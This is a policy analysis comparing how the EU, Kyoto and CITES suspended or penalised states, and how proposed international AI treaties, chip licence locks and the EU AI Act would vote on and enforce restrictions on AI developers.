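Orbán never met the conditions for the frozen €6.3 billion, and part of it expired. By October 2026 Hungary could recover only €4.2 billion, according to Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026). Péter Magyar's new government widened the Integrity Authority's powers, tightened the rules on procurement and politicians' asset declarations, and changed the system of university trusts. It notified the Commission of these reforms on 9 September. On 23 September the Commission proposed lifting the measures, and the Council agreed by qualified majority on 13 October.

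The freeze lasted almost four years but ended within five weeks of the new government's notification. The main reforms came from a change of government, and it is unclear whether the freeze helped bring that change about. It did give the new government a reason to hurry. According to Mediafax's *Consiliul UE a încheiat mecanismul de condiționalitate impus Ungariei*, Magyar had agreed with the Commission's president on the release of €16.4 billion in total in return for reforms and investment plans. About €2.2 billion of that still depended on academic freedom.

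Releasing withheld funds quickly can weaken a government's incentive to complete its reforms. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) reports that the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele argued in May that the EU should pay Hungary only once it was actually applying the new laws, because they thought the Commission had released Poland's money too soon after the 2023 Polish election.

### Fines and the ruling on EU values

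The Court of Justice can fine a government that ignores one of its judgments if the Commission asks it to, and other governments have no vote on the fine. In 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary was denying asylum seekers a proper procedure. In June 2024, with the rules still in place, it fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of non-compliance. TRT World's *EU's top court fines Hungary $216M for not following asylum laws* quotes the Court as calling the failure "unprecedented and exceptionally serious".

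The Commission deducts the fine from Hungary's EU payments, so the government cannot refuse to pay. Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* put the total at €930 million in June 2026. Orbán did not change the rules, and for months neither did Magyar. By early December the daily fine had cost Magyar's government more than €200 million.

Magyar called the fine unjust and wanted it back, along with about €2 billion in recovery funds that Hungary had lost by missing deadlines. In Mediafax's *Premierul Ungariei cere UE să returneze amenzile pentru migrație și fondurile blocate*, he says he expects to succeed because the EU budget requires unanimity. His government, though friendly, was thus counting on the same veto that Orbán had used in 2020.

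Hungary and the Commission were close to a deal as of 3 December 2026, according to Portfolio's *Egyetlen húzással inthet búcsút a magyar kormány a milliárdos uniós büntetésnek* (2026). Two temporary migration rules were due to expire at the end of the year. In September, Magyar had suggested lifting them for as little as one day to meet the conditions formally, then introducing equally strict rules that EU law would allow. The Commission insisted that Hungary carry out the Court's judgments in full.

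In the credibility condition, p × C > G, the probability p of this penalty was 1 because Hungary was already paying it. The cost C was about €365 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the country's economic output. Both prime ministers evidently thought a strict asylum policy was worth more than that to them at home, so the penalty, though certain, was too small to change conduct.

The case on EU values, C-769/22, began with a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted what minors could see about homosexuality and transgender people. On 21 April 2026, the Court ruled that the law breached EU rules on services and data protection, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and, for the first time in any case, Article 2 of the EU treaty. The ruling came close to the step that governments had avoided under Article 7, and it required no government's vote. But the Court cannot suspend a state's voting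 rights, and it reserved findings of an Article 2 breach for "manifest and particularly serious breaches", as Wahl records. SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026) supports this high threshold because it protects national sovereignty.

The ruling came nine days after Orbán lost the election, so it is no evidence of how he would have responded. In October the new parliament replaced the 2021 law, according to Refresher's *EÚ ukončila konanie voči Maďarsku*. The EU was then still withholding some money over child protection legislation, and in November the MEP Tineke Strik asked for stronger LGBT rights.

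| Pressure on Hungary | Who decides | Cost to Hungary | Response under Orbán | Response under Magyar, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 hearings | The Council presidency sets the agenda | None | No progress on most concerns | Regular updates on reforms |
| Freeze under Regulation 2020/2092 | Council, by qualified majority | €6.3 billion frozen | New anti-corruption body, which the Commission thought insufficient | Wider reforms, after which the Council lifted the freeze |
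| Conditions on cohesion funds | Commission | Nearly €22 billion withheld | Court reforms in 2023, for which the Commission released €10.2 billion | Further reforms, with some money still blocked |
| Asylum fine | Court of Justice | €200 million and €1 million a day | None | Talks, but no change in the rules yet |
| Ruling in C-769/22 | Court of Justice | No fine so far | Too late to test | New law in October 2026 |

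### The frozen money and the 2026 election

The Hungarian MEP Klára Dobrev argues that Orbán could not have built what she calls his "mafia state" without EU funds, and that it collapsed because the EU stopped paying in 2022, as tportal reports. By late 2025 the Commission had suspended around €18 billion under its various mechanisms, or 8 to 9 per cent of Hungary's annual output. Magyar built his campaign on a promise to unlock the money, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro*.

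But the timing fits her claim poorly. Fidesz still came first in Hungary's European election of June 2024, eighteen months after the freeze. By 2026 the opposition had changed. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes how Magyar, once an ally of Orbán, replaced a fragmented field of parties with a single strong challenger. He had broken with the government early in 2024 during a scandal unrelated to EU funds, over a presidential pardon for a man who had helped to cover up child abuse.

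Hungarians were also unhappy with the economy and public services. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *EU–Hungary rule of law clashes intensify* lists a poor economic outlook, bad schools and hospitals, and the loss of EU money among the troubles facing Fidesz in 2025. These causes overlap, since a government with more EU money could have spent more on hospitals. The freeze probably contributed to Orbán's defeat, but the evidence does not show that it was decisive. One useful test would be whether Fidesz lost more votes in the districts that had relied most on EU projects than in similar districts that had relied on them less.

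Some researchers expected penalties to have the opposite effect. In *Playing the Blame Game on Brussels* (2017), Bernd Schlipphak and Oliver Treib argue that a government can gain support at home by presenting EU measures as an attack on the nation. Their cases, Austria in 2000 and Hungary, show how such a backlash could work but not how often it occurs. Orbán tried this approach, and the Jacques Delors Institute (2026) observed anti-EU tirades and vast campaign spending shortly before the vote. He still lost to Magyar's Tisza party, which won 141 of the 199 seats on a record turnout of 79 per cent. The penalties may have led some voters to rally to Orbán, but too few to keep him in office.

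### Threats that nobody carried out

The fact that Article 7 has never led to a suspension does not prove that it failed, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. Article 7 did not deter the conduct that prompted the two cases, but it could have deterred something worse.

One press account suggests that the Article 7 procedure had begun to worry Orbán. In spring 2025 the investigative news site VSquare reported, citing unnamed sources close to the government, that he no longer saw the procedure as just a political dispute with Brussels. According to bne IntelliNews's summary, he feared that if the procedure advanced towards suspension, Tisza could turn the 2026 election into a referendum on Hungary's EU membership. Daily News Hungary's *PM Viktor Orbán takes EU’s Article 7 seriously* adds that some of his allies were wavering.

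This is weak evidence of deterrence. Nobody can check the sources, and the later articles all repeat the same report, so they do not confirm one another. Orbán's conduct that year mostly suggests that he was not deterred. According to Direkt36's *The situation is tense*, he announced a crackdown on civil society groups and media outlets in a closed-door speech on 18 February, because he thought Donald Trump's return to office had made it possible. His majority passed the law against Pride marches in March and introduced a bill against foreign-funded organisations in May. It postponed the vote on that bill in June, but the party's parliamentary leader attributed the delay to disagreement over the details.

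If the account is accurate, the threat Orbán feared was how voters would react to a procedure that was moving forward, and that reaction did not require a unanimous finding of breach. A warning could then have done him serious political harm even with Slovakia's veto in place. The Council never issued one, so this has not been tested.

The evidence that threatened fines work is firmer. In 2017 Hungary passed a law that made foreign-funded civil society groups register as such, and the Court of Justice ruled against it in June 2020. The government left the law in place until the Commission took the first step towards a fine in February 2021. Hungary's parliament repealed it that spring but gave the state auditor new powers over many of the same groups.

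Poland's Law and Justice government also gave way to such a threat. In November 2017 the Court ordered it to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest or pay at least €100,000 a day. The logging stopped, and the Court never imposed the fine. At the same time, the government was ignoring the Commission's recommendations on the courts. But it cared far less about logging than about the courts, and the Court could impose the fine without any other government's approval.

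Daniel Drezner found a similar pattern in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), a statistical study of American economic pressure on other countries. Many disputes ended at the threat stage, and targets conceded more in those disputes than in the ones where sanctions took effect. Governments that intend to give way tend to do so before the penalty arrives, so the governments that are punished are mostly the stubborn ones. Studies of imposed sanctions alone therefore underestimate what threats achieve.

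### Suspension from emissions trading

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade emission permits with one another. A country could trade only if it kept proper records of its emissions and permits. The enforcement branch of the protocol's compliance committee could suspend a country's right to trade. No single government could block a suspension, because the branch's ten members served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and could vote if they failed to reach consensus. A decision then needed three quarters of those voting, including a majority of the members from countries with emission targets and a majority of those from countries without.

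A case usually began when a team of technical experts found a problem in a country's records. The branch then heard from the government, issued a preliminary finding and let the government respond before making the finding final. This took a few months under the fast procedure for trading rights.

Between 2008 and 2012 the branch suspended at least six countries from trading. Greece and Bulgaria each returned after about seven months, Ukraine after five, Romania and Lithuania after ten or eleven, and Croatia after just over two years. Ukraine, Romania and Bulgaria had large surpluses of permits to sell because their heavy industry had shrunk after 1990. Suspension cost them income, and repairing a record-keeping system was cheap by comparison. Croatia, by contrast, disputed the method for calculating its emissions allowance, and complying meant giving up millions of tonnes of that allowance.

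In 2008 Canada avoided suspension by completing its permit registry after the experts had reported the gap, and the branch dropped the case. The warning appears to have worked, but Canada faced a definite penalty if it did not comply and had little reason to resist.

The system could easily penalise a country that wanted to trade emissions, but it did much less when more was at stake, because a country could avoid the penalty by leaving. A country that emitted more than its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. Canada was heading for a large overshoot, and in December 2011 it announced that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister said that staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

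### Suspension of wildlife trade

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) requires permits for trade in listed animals and plants. Its Standing Committee, whose members represent the world's regions, can recommend that all other parties stop trading in those species with a country that breaks the rules. It typically does so when a country has no national law to implement the convention, has not reported its trade for several years or does not control its exports. The committee first offers advice, then asks for a plan with deadlines and issues a formal caution, and recommends a suspension only if these steps fail. It seeks consensus but can decide by a simple majority. Its recommendations are not binding, but other countries generally follow them.

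CITES bodies have recommended trade suspensions against several dozen countries since 1985, far more countries than the Kyoto branch has suspended. Some suspensions ended quickly. Thailand's wildlife trade was suspended in April 1991 and resumed about a year later, after the country passed a new law. Mexico was suspended in March 2023 because it had not stopped illegal fishing that was killing the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. Trade reopened in less than three weeks, after Mexico submitted a better plan. Guinea's commercial wildlife trade was suspended in 2013 over fraudulent export permits and was still suspended ten years later.

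Countries with valuable legal exports have good reason to comply. A government with little legal trade may see no point in complying, and one without the officials to run a permit system may be unable to. The quick returns to trade show only compliance on paper. Mexico regained its trade in exchange for a plan, before anyone could know whether the plan would protect the vaquita. Suspensions also hurt legal exporters more than smugglers.

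| | Kyoto enforcement branch | CITES Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed if there is no consensus | Three quarters, with majorities in both groups of countries | Simple majority |
| Suspensions | At least six countries, 2008 to 2012 | Several dozen countries since 1985 |
| Time to return | Five to eleven months for five countries, just over two years for Croatia | From under three weeks to more than ten years |
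| Main limit | Most cases concerned record-keeping, and a country could leave | Governments can regain trade through laws and plans while smuggling continues |

Neither regime had a comparison group of countries that broke the same rules without facing suspension, so some of these governments might have corrected their records or passed their laws without the threat. Researchers could partly test this for CITES by comparing countries just before and just after the committee set a deadline. If new laws cluster in the last weeks before a suspension would begin, the threat is probably responsible.

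## Proposed international AI bodies and how they would vote

No international body has the power to stop frontier developers worldwide from training or deploying AI models. The EU and some national governments have legal powers over models offered in their own territory, but the international bodies described below exist only as proposals. Their voting rules differ widely. Under one draft treaty, a majority of a 15-member council could find that a government had broken the rules, while under another, either the United States or China could block such a finding alone. Some technical designs would instead let computing continue only while several governments agree to it.

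### Two treaty drafts

The most detailed drafts come from people linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) followed in November, with a different governing structure. Both drafts are illustrations, and the September drafters admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

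The two drafts ban much the same things. Both limit training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Training a new model could use at most 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model at most 10²³. Any training run above 10²² would need monitoring. Frontier developers would have to stop training new models on anything like their present scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the November agreement, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ by 2025.

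Both drafts also restrict research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, including work on better chips. They restrict deployment much less. Developers could keep offering existing models, but only on chips that inspectors can monitor. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, which would take any model running there offline.

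In both drafts the members are states. A company that broke the rules would have no vote, but its home government might have one.

### A council of fifteen

The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of 15 countries. Article III would give the five permanent members of the UN Security Council permanent seats, but no veto. All members of the agency would elect the other ten countries, spread across the world's regions, for two-year terms. Each of the 15 would have one vote.

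A majority of the council could order an inspection or find a violation. After finding a violation, the council could require more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. It would need a two-thirds majority to appoint or dismiss the agency's Director-General, or to exempt activities such as medical AI from the training limits.

The draft does not say whether an accused council member may vote on its own case, but under this rule its vote would seldom matter. Suppose a finding requires eight of the 15 votes, the accused votes against it, and each of the other 14 members independently has a 90 per cent chance of voting in favour. The finding would pass 99.98 per cent of the time. If all 14 had to agree, it would pass 23 per cent of the time.

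The draft is also unclear about what counts as a majority. Ten members must be present for the council to act. If a majority of those voting is enough, six countries could find against another, and the six might include neither the United States nor China. Bernard Baruch's 1946 plan for atomic energy likewise denied the great powers a veto over punishment, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

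### A council of two

The November agreement's Executive Council begins with only the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, though it can admit others. It takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, which MIRI's summary calls "unanimous consensus", so nothing changes if the two disagree. Each country can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which monitors chips and training. Other countries could join the agreement and take part in some discussions, but they would have no vote, even on amendments that bind them.

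Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without both countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect that once the two have agreed, most other states will join, partly under pressure.

Under this arrangement, either founding member could block action against itself. EU Article 7 removes the accused state's vote, but the proposal's articles on the council, inspections and disputes contain no such rule. If the United States suspected China of secretly training a banned model, China could withhold its consent to an inspection and then to a finding of violation. Scher and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but it follows from the wording of those articles. In the credibility condition, p × C > G, the probability p of a council penalty would be zero for either founding member, so no council penalty, however large, would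 deter it.

The threat of suspension would be fairly credible for countries other than the United States and China. If those two each had an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting a finding, both would support it 81 per cent of the time, far more often than 26 governments would all do so. But a close ally of either would be as safe as Hungary was with Slovakia's promise of a veto.

If a clause excluded the accused from voting in a two-member council, one member would judge the other alone, and neither is likely to accept that. Exclusion becomes workable only if the council grows. With five members, four would vote, and under the same assumption all four would agree 66 per cent of the time.

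Scher and colleagues rely on other means to restrain the United States and China. Each country would run its own verification using its intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Each would also have inspectors at every large training site, and any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before it began. Either country could therefore stop the other's declared training by refusing to sign. Secret runs would escape this check, and they are also where the council's consent to an inspection matters most.

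Both drafts let any member take "protective actions" against a country or group that is trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes, normally after sanctions have failed. Members can act without a prior vote, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Under the November rules, the country that acted could apparently block a finding that it had gone too far.

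The final threat against China or the United States is thus an attack by the other. An attack would do enormous damage, but both countries have nuclear weapons, so neither would expect to be attacked over anything less than an immediate danger. The draft has few believable penalties for a founding member that slightly exceeds a limit or hides a small cluster of chips.

### The Director-General's thirty days

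Both drafts allow the Director-General, without a vote, to immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would endanger security. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it.

This power is meant for sudden technical advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, a cut of about 9 per cent every thirty days. A council could keep up with that pace. But they also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. After another such discovery, a developer within the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that used to take 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To keep the limit as strict as before, the Director-General would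 have to lower it to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP at once.

Whether an emergency change lasts beyond thirty days depends on the voting rule. Under the September draft, the council first seeks consensus. If it has none after 24 hours, it votes, and a majority of those present and voting can keep the change. Under the November draft, the United States and China must both approve the change, so either could restore the old limit by doing nothing. According to the commentary, any council member can veto the technical body's quick decisions, which suggests that one country could also cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are up.

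In both drafts, Article III leaves unclear whether the Director-General may issue the same change again after it lapses. If this is allowed, one official could keep an emergency limit in force for months without the council's approval. Otherwise, a government could wait for the limit to lapse and then continue a dangerous project.

The power also depends on having a Director-General in office. Ten votes can appoint one under the September draft, but the November draft requires the support of both founding members, so either could leave the post empty, as the United States did with the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. Inspections have a similar weakness in both drafts, because the accused country must approve the inspectors. The technical staff are supposed to agree lists of acceptable inspectors with governments in advance, but a government that expects to be accused could be slow to accept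 names.

### How long the warnings last

Before the council considers an alleged violation, a member must raise its concern with the government it accuses. That government must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then orders an inspection, the government has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They think even five days may be too long.

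Together these deadlines allow the accused less than a week for explanation and a day for access, whereas the Article 7 hearings on Hungary went on for years. But the article on disputes in each draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, so the members judging the accused can take as long as they like. Article 7 stalled at this point, after the hearings and before a vote.

The drafts also differ in what happens if no decision is made. Under the September draft, a government reports a planned training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency, and the run may go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it needs. Under the November draft, the run cannot begin without written approval, however long the inspectors take.

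### Leaving to escape a penalty

Canada escaped its penalty under the Kyoto Protocol by withdrawing. Both drafts try to prevent members from avoiding penalties this way. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and spend that time handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the remaining members may still take protective actions against it.

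Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to compete with the members, he wants them to be able to respond before it catches up. The fastest builders have taken about four months to complete a frontier data centre. Twelve months' notice gives the others longer to react to a member that leaves in bad faith, but it also binds honest members for longer if the agreement is failing.

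Finke assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, and he thinks the great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Hungary's government put up with years of public criticism, which suggests that reputation alone is a weak restraint when a government badly wants what it gains by breaking the rules.

### Safety institutes and graduated penalties

Other proposals give less detail about voting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier ideas and combines them in a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would set a training threshold above which developers must undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models for dangerous abilities, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.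 By early 2025, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each had such an institute or something similar.

A technical judgement would then trigger the pause, so heads of government would not have to condemn a colleague. But each institute belongs to a government, which could put pressure on it. The treaty's abstract does not specify how many institutes must agree. That number could matter as much as the voting rule in a council, because if all of them had to agree, the institute in a developer's home country could protect the developer by withholding its agreement.

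The limit on training compute also determines how often the question comes up. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low limit would send many harmless projects to the institutes, and a high one would miss smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download and run them. Withdrawing a developer's deployment rights does little once thousands of people have copies, so he would put the controls in the chips that run the models. An international body would certify that users and their chips follow the rules, and it would respond to breaches in stages:

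1. A first breach leads to compulsory corrections and closer monitoring.
2. If the breach continues, the body suspends the certificate, which cuts the offender off from some of the computing systems under its control.
3. Serious or repeated breaches go to an international enforcement body, and governments may then restrict chip exports or deny access to shared computing.

Of the proposals discussed here, Gomes's comes closest to the stages of Article 7, but the order is different. Article 7 requires a unanimous finding before any loss of rights, while Gomes would suspend a certificate at the second stage and leave the diplomatically difficult step until last. He does not say who votes at any stage or by what majority. He models the third stage on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board reports offenders to the UN Security Council. If an AI body did the same, the five permanent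 members could again protect themselves and their friends from the heaviest penalties, but the certificate would already be suspended.

| Proposal | What it could stop | Who decides, and by what majority | Whether the accused votes | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 treaty | Training and research, and deployment on chips that inspectors cannot verify | Council of 15, by majority; two thirds for exemptions and the Director-General | Silent | A query, with five days to explain, then a possible inspection |
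| November 2025 agreement | The same | United States and China, by consensus | Nothing excludes it | The same |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development above a training limit | A network of safety institutes; the abstract gives no majority | Not addressed in the abstract | Audits |
| Gomes | Use of certified chips and shared computing | An international body; silent on the majority | Silent | Corrections and closer monitoring |

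Two further proposals rely on ownership and trade instead of a trial of the accused. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has suggested that a group of countries build the most capable AI together, as governments once ran communications satellites through Intelsat. Members would vote in proportion to the share of the project they own. A member with more than half the shares could win any simple majority vote alone, and one with more than a third could block any decision that required two thirds. The largest investor would therefore have a veto in practice. The members could vote to stop the project's own training or releases, but they could stop outside developers only if they also banned rival projects at home.

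Haydn Belfield has proposed an International AI Agency that would check how well each country regulates its frontier developers. Under an accompanying agreement, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Because this ban would apply by default until a country earned its certificate, the other countries would not have to agree on a punishment. The threat would be strong against countries that depend on imported chips, but much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips. It would also weaken against China as China learned to make its own.

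### Capability alerts

Several proposals would start the process with a capability alert, a technical warning about a model's abilities. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, described one version in a statement from Venice in September 2024. An earlier statement from Beijing had listed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The Venice statement added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer would need only limited testing for a model below the threshold, but would have to give its national authorities much stronger evidence of safety for a model above it.

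A warning under Article 7 is a political judgement, whereas an alert is a test result and can occur even when the developer has broken no rule. Because an alert isn't an accusation, governments should find it easier to accept. Once a model crosses the threshold, the burden of proof also shifts to the developer, who must show that the model is safe.

The MIRI-linked drafts go further and allow an alert to stop training. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency in the September draft can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The technical body in the November draft has the same power, but its decisions can be vetoed, so the United States or China could cancel a pause on one of its own companies. An alert leads to action faster than a political warning only if its consequences require no vote, or if a vote is needed only to lift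 the pause.

Alerts can also be wrong. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a test can greatly alter a model's score, and that testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. The UK's institute has conceded that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer difficult questions about biology is probably no use to someone making a biological weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Governments that treated every high score as an emergency would stop many harmless models and might then ignore alerts. Righetti would prefer tests whose results would convince a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training can make a biological weapon with a model's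 help.

An alert may also come too late for a limit on training. Scher and colleagues chose limits based on computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If tests reveal a dangerous ability after training, the model already exists, so the body needs power over its deployment. Their draft focuses on training, and they acknowledge that controlling the use of finished models would require more intrusive measures.

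### Chips that need several keys

Under a voting system, an activity continues unless members vote to interrupt it. Engineers could reverse that default by building chips that work only while several governments allow them to. Each chip would contain a secure module that checks for a digital licence, which would be valid only if each government had signed it with its own secret key. When the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new one. The chip can check a licence without an internet connection, so the system could also cover military and other isolated computers.

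Under this arrangement, a developer needs unanimous approval to continue. Any government that thinks the developer has broken the rules can stop it by declining to sign the next licence, and the accused cannot outvote that government. The UN sanctions on Iran returned in a similar way, but they depended on governments to apply them, and some could refuse, whereas nobody has to enforce an expired licence.

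Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make withdrawal harder, though their draft includes none of them. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. They could require all new chips to have locks that need regular approval from several countries. Or they could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

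A switch stops a chip only when it receives a signal, which a country that planned to cheat would try to block. A lock stops the chip when it expires unless it is renewed, so cutting the connection would not keep the chip running. But a lock can also stop a chip by accident, because of a lost key, a software fault or an office that forgot to renew.

The risk of error depends heavily on how many refusals are needed to stop a chip. Suppose ten governments, not including the developer's own, independently decide each month whether to renew a licence. Each mistakenly refuses one renewal in a hundred and has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous project and refusing to renew its licence.

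| Refusals needed to stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful stop each month | Chance of stopping a dangerous project at the next renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 9.6% | Almost 100% |
| 4 of 10 | About 1 in 500,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 of 10 | Almost zero | 11% |

If one refusal is enough to stop a developer, a harmless developer has about a 70 per cent chance of being wrongly stopped at least once in a year. With two key-holders instead of ten, the chance is still 21 per cent. In this model, requiring four refusals out of ten removes almost all of these errors and reduces safety very little. The weak assumption, as with votes under Article 7, is that the key-holders decide independently. One false intelligence report could mislead several governments at once. And if seven of the ten were firm allies of the developer's government, the other three could never stop the developer, because four refusals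 are needed.

A wrongful stop could do serious damage if hospitals, banks or power companies depended on the chips. The damage would be smaller if a missed renewal led to gradual restrictions. Gomes proposes that chips that fail to report on time should lose some of their abilities but not shut down immediately.

Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent than error. A government that holds a key can threaten to withhold it over a trade dispute or a war, just as Viktor Orbán used his foreign policy vetoes to win concessions. The target could lose its computing without having broken any rule on AI. Mutual keys offer some protection, because a country that stops its rival's chips should expect the rival to retaliate in the same way. But fear of retaliation would also discourage a government from using its key against a real but minor breach. A threat to use a mutual key is most believable when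 the danger is so great that a government would accept losing its own AI industry to prevent it.

Gomes reports similar concerns from other researchers. Jai Vipra has warned that governments could use such controls to shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including that of rivals to companies they favour. Lennart Heim has pointed out that even close allies might refuse to buy chips that another country could switch off. If enough buyers refuse and turn to chips without locks, the controls will cover only the most cooperative users. Older chips would be outside the system anyway and would remain in use for years.

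To prevent abuse, Gomes wants several parties to authorise any slowdown, loss of a licence or restriction on where a chip can run. He compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one person's consent. Independent auditors could examine a permanent record of who ordered each step, and the rules would lapse unless governments renewed them. But shared authorisation brings back the voting problem, since the cryptography can require several signatures either to stop a chip or to keep it running. One ally can protect the accused if every key-holder has to sign the order to stop, as under Article 7, while requiring every signature on a licence to continue lets one hostile government halt an innocent developer.

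Governments could study these risks before depending on such chips. They could fit locks to a few research clusters, let several countries hold the keys for a year or two, and count how often a renewal failed and why. The trial would give a realistic figure for accidental stops to replace the guess in the table above. It could not show how a government would behave in a crisis, when withholding a key would give it a real advantage.

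## Whether lessons from suspending states apply to AI developers

Two authorities can already take an AI model off the market without a vote by other governments. In August 2026, the European Commission gained that power over models offered in the EU. In June of that year, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks. The record of Article 7 applies to AI developers only in part, because in both cases a single authority decides and the target is a company.

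### From an expert alert to a withdrawal in the EU

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls the enforcement model a hybrid because the Commission and the member states share the work. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of tasks.

A case can begin with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk, which cover the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵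 FLOP. Of the powers now in force, the panel's power to send alerts is the closest to a capability alert, though the experts have to vote on each one.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of 60, for an alert. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, as a government's abstention does at the warning stage of Article 7. The experts sit in a personal capacity and cannot work for a company that provides models. No European country can have more than three nationals on the panel, so even a government that controlled its own nationals would have little influence.

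| Step | Article | Who decides | Role of the member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 31 of the panel's 60 experts | None |
| Request for information | 91 | Commission; 20 experts can ask for one | The AI Office informs their representatives |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | AI Office | The AI Office consults their representatives |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Commission | The AI Office informs their representatives |

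Once the AI Office has all the information it needs, it has two weeks to close an alert or start using its powers. If the provider's documents are insufficient, or the alert concerns a systemic risk, *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Office evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A committee of the member states votes on the general rules for these evaluations but not on whether to evaluate a particular model.

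*Article 93*, in the same European Commission edition, lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article calls this a "request", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only a request to reduce a risk expressly depends on an evaluation, so the Act, as worded, seems to allow a withdrawal without an earlier alert or evaluation, much as the European Council can find a breach under Article 7 without a prior warning.

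The AI Office may first hold a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The text reproduced by Springlex (2024) also gives providers the procedural rights in an earlier EU law on product checks. That law gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is urgent.

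No member state votes on the order, so a French developer could not rely on a French veto, nor an American one on a friendly government in the Council. Each state has one commissioner, who must act independently of it, and the commissioners decide by simple majority. A developer's home government could still put pressure on them, for example by threatening tariffs.

The fine may be too small to make a company obey. Suppose a company has a yearly turnover of €50 billion, with €10 billion coming from the EU, all from one model. The largest fine would be €1.5 billion, but withdrawing the model for three months would cost €2.5 billion in sales. Ignoring a request to withdraw it could then be cheaper than obeying, unless the company could sell an older model instead or expected further fines.

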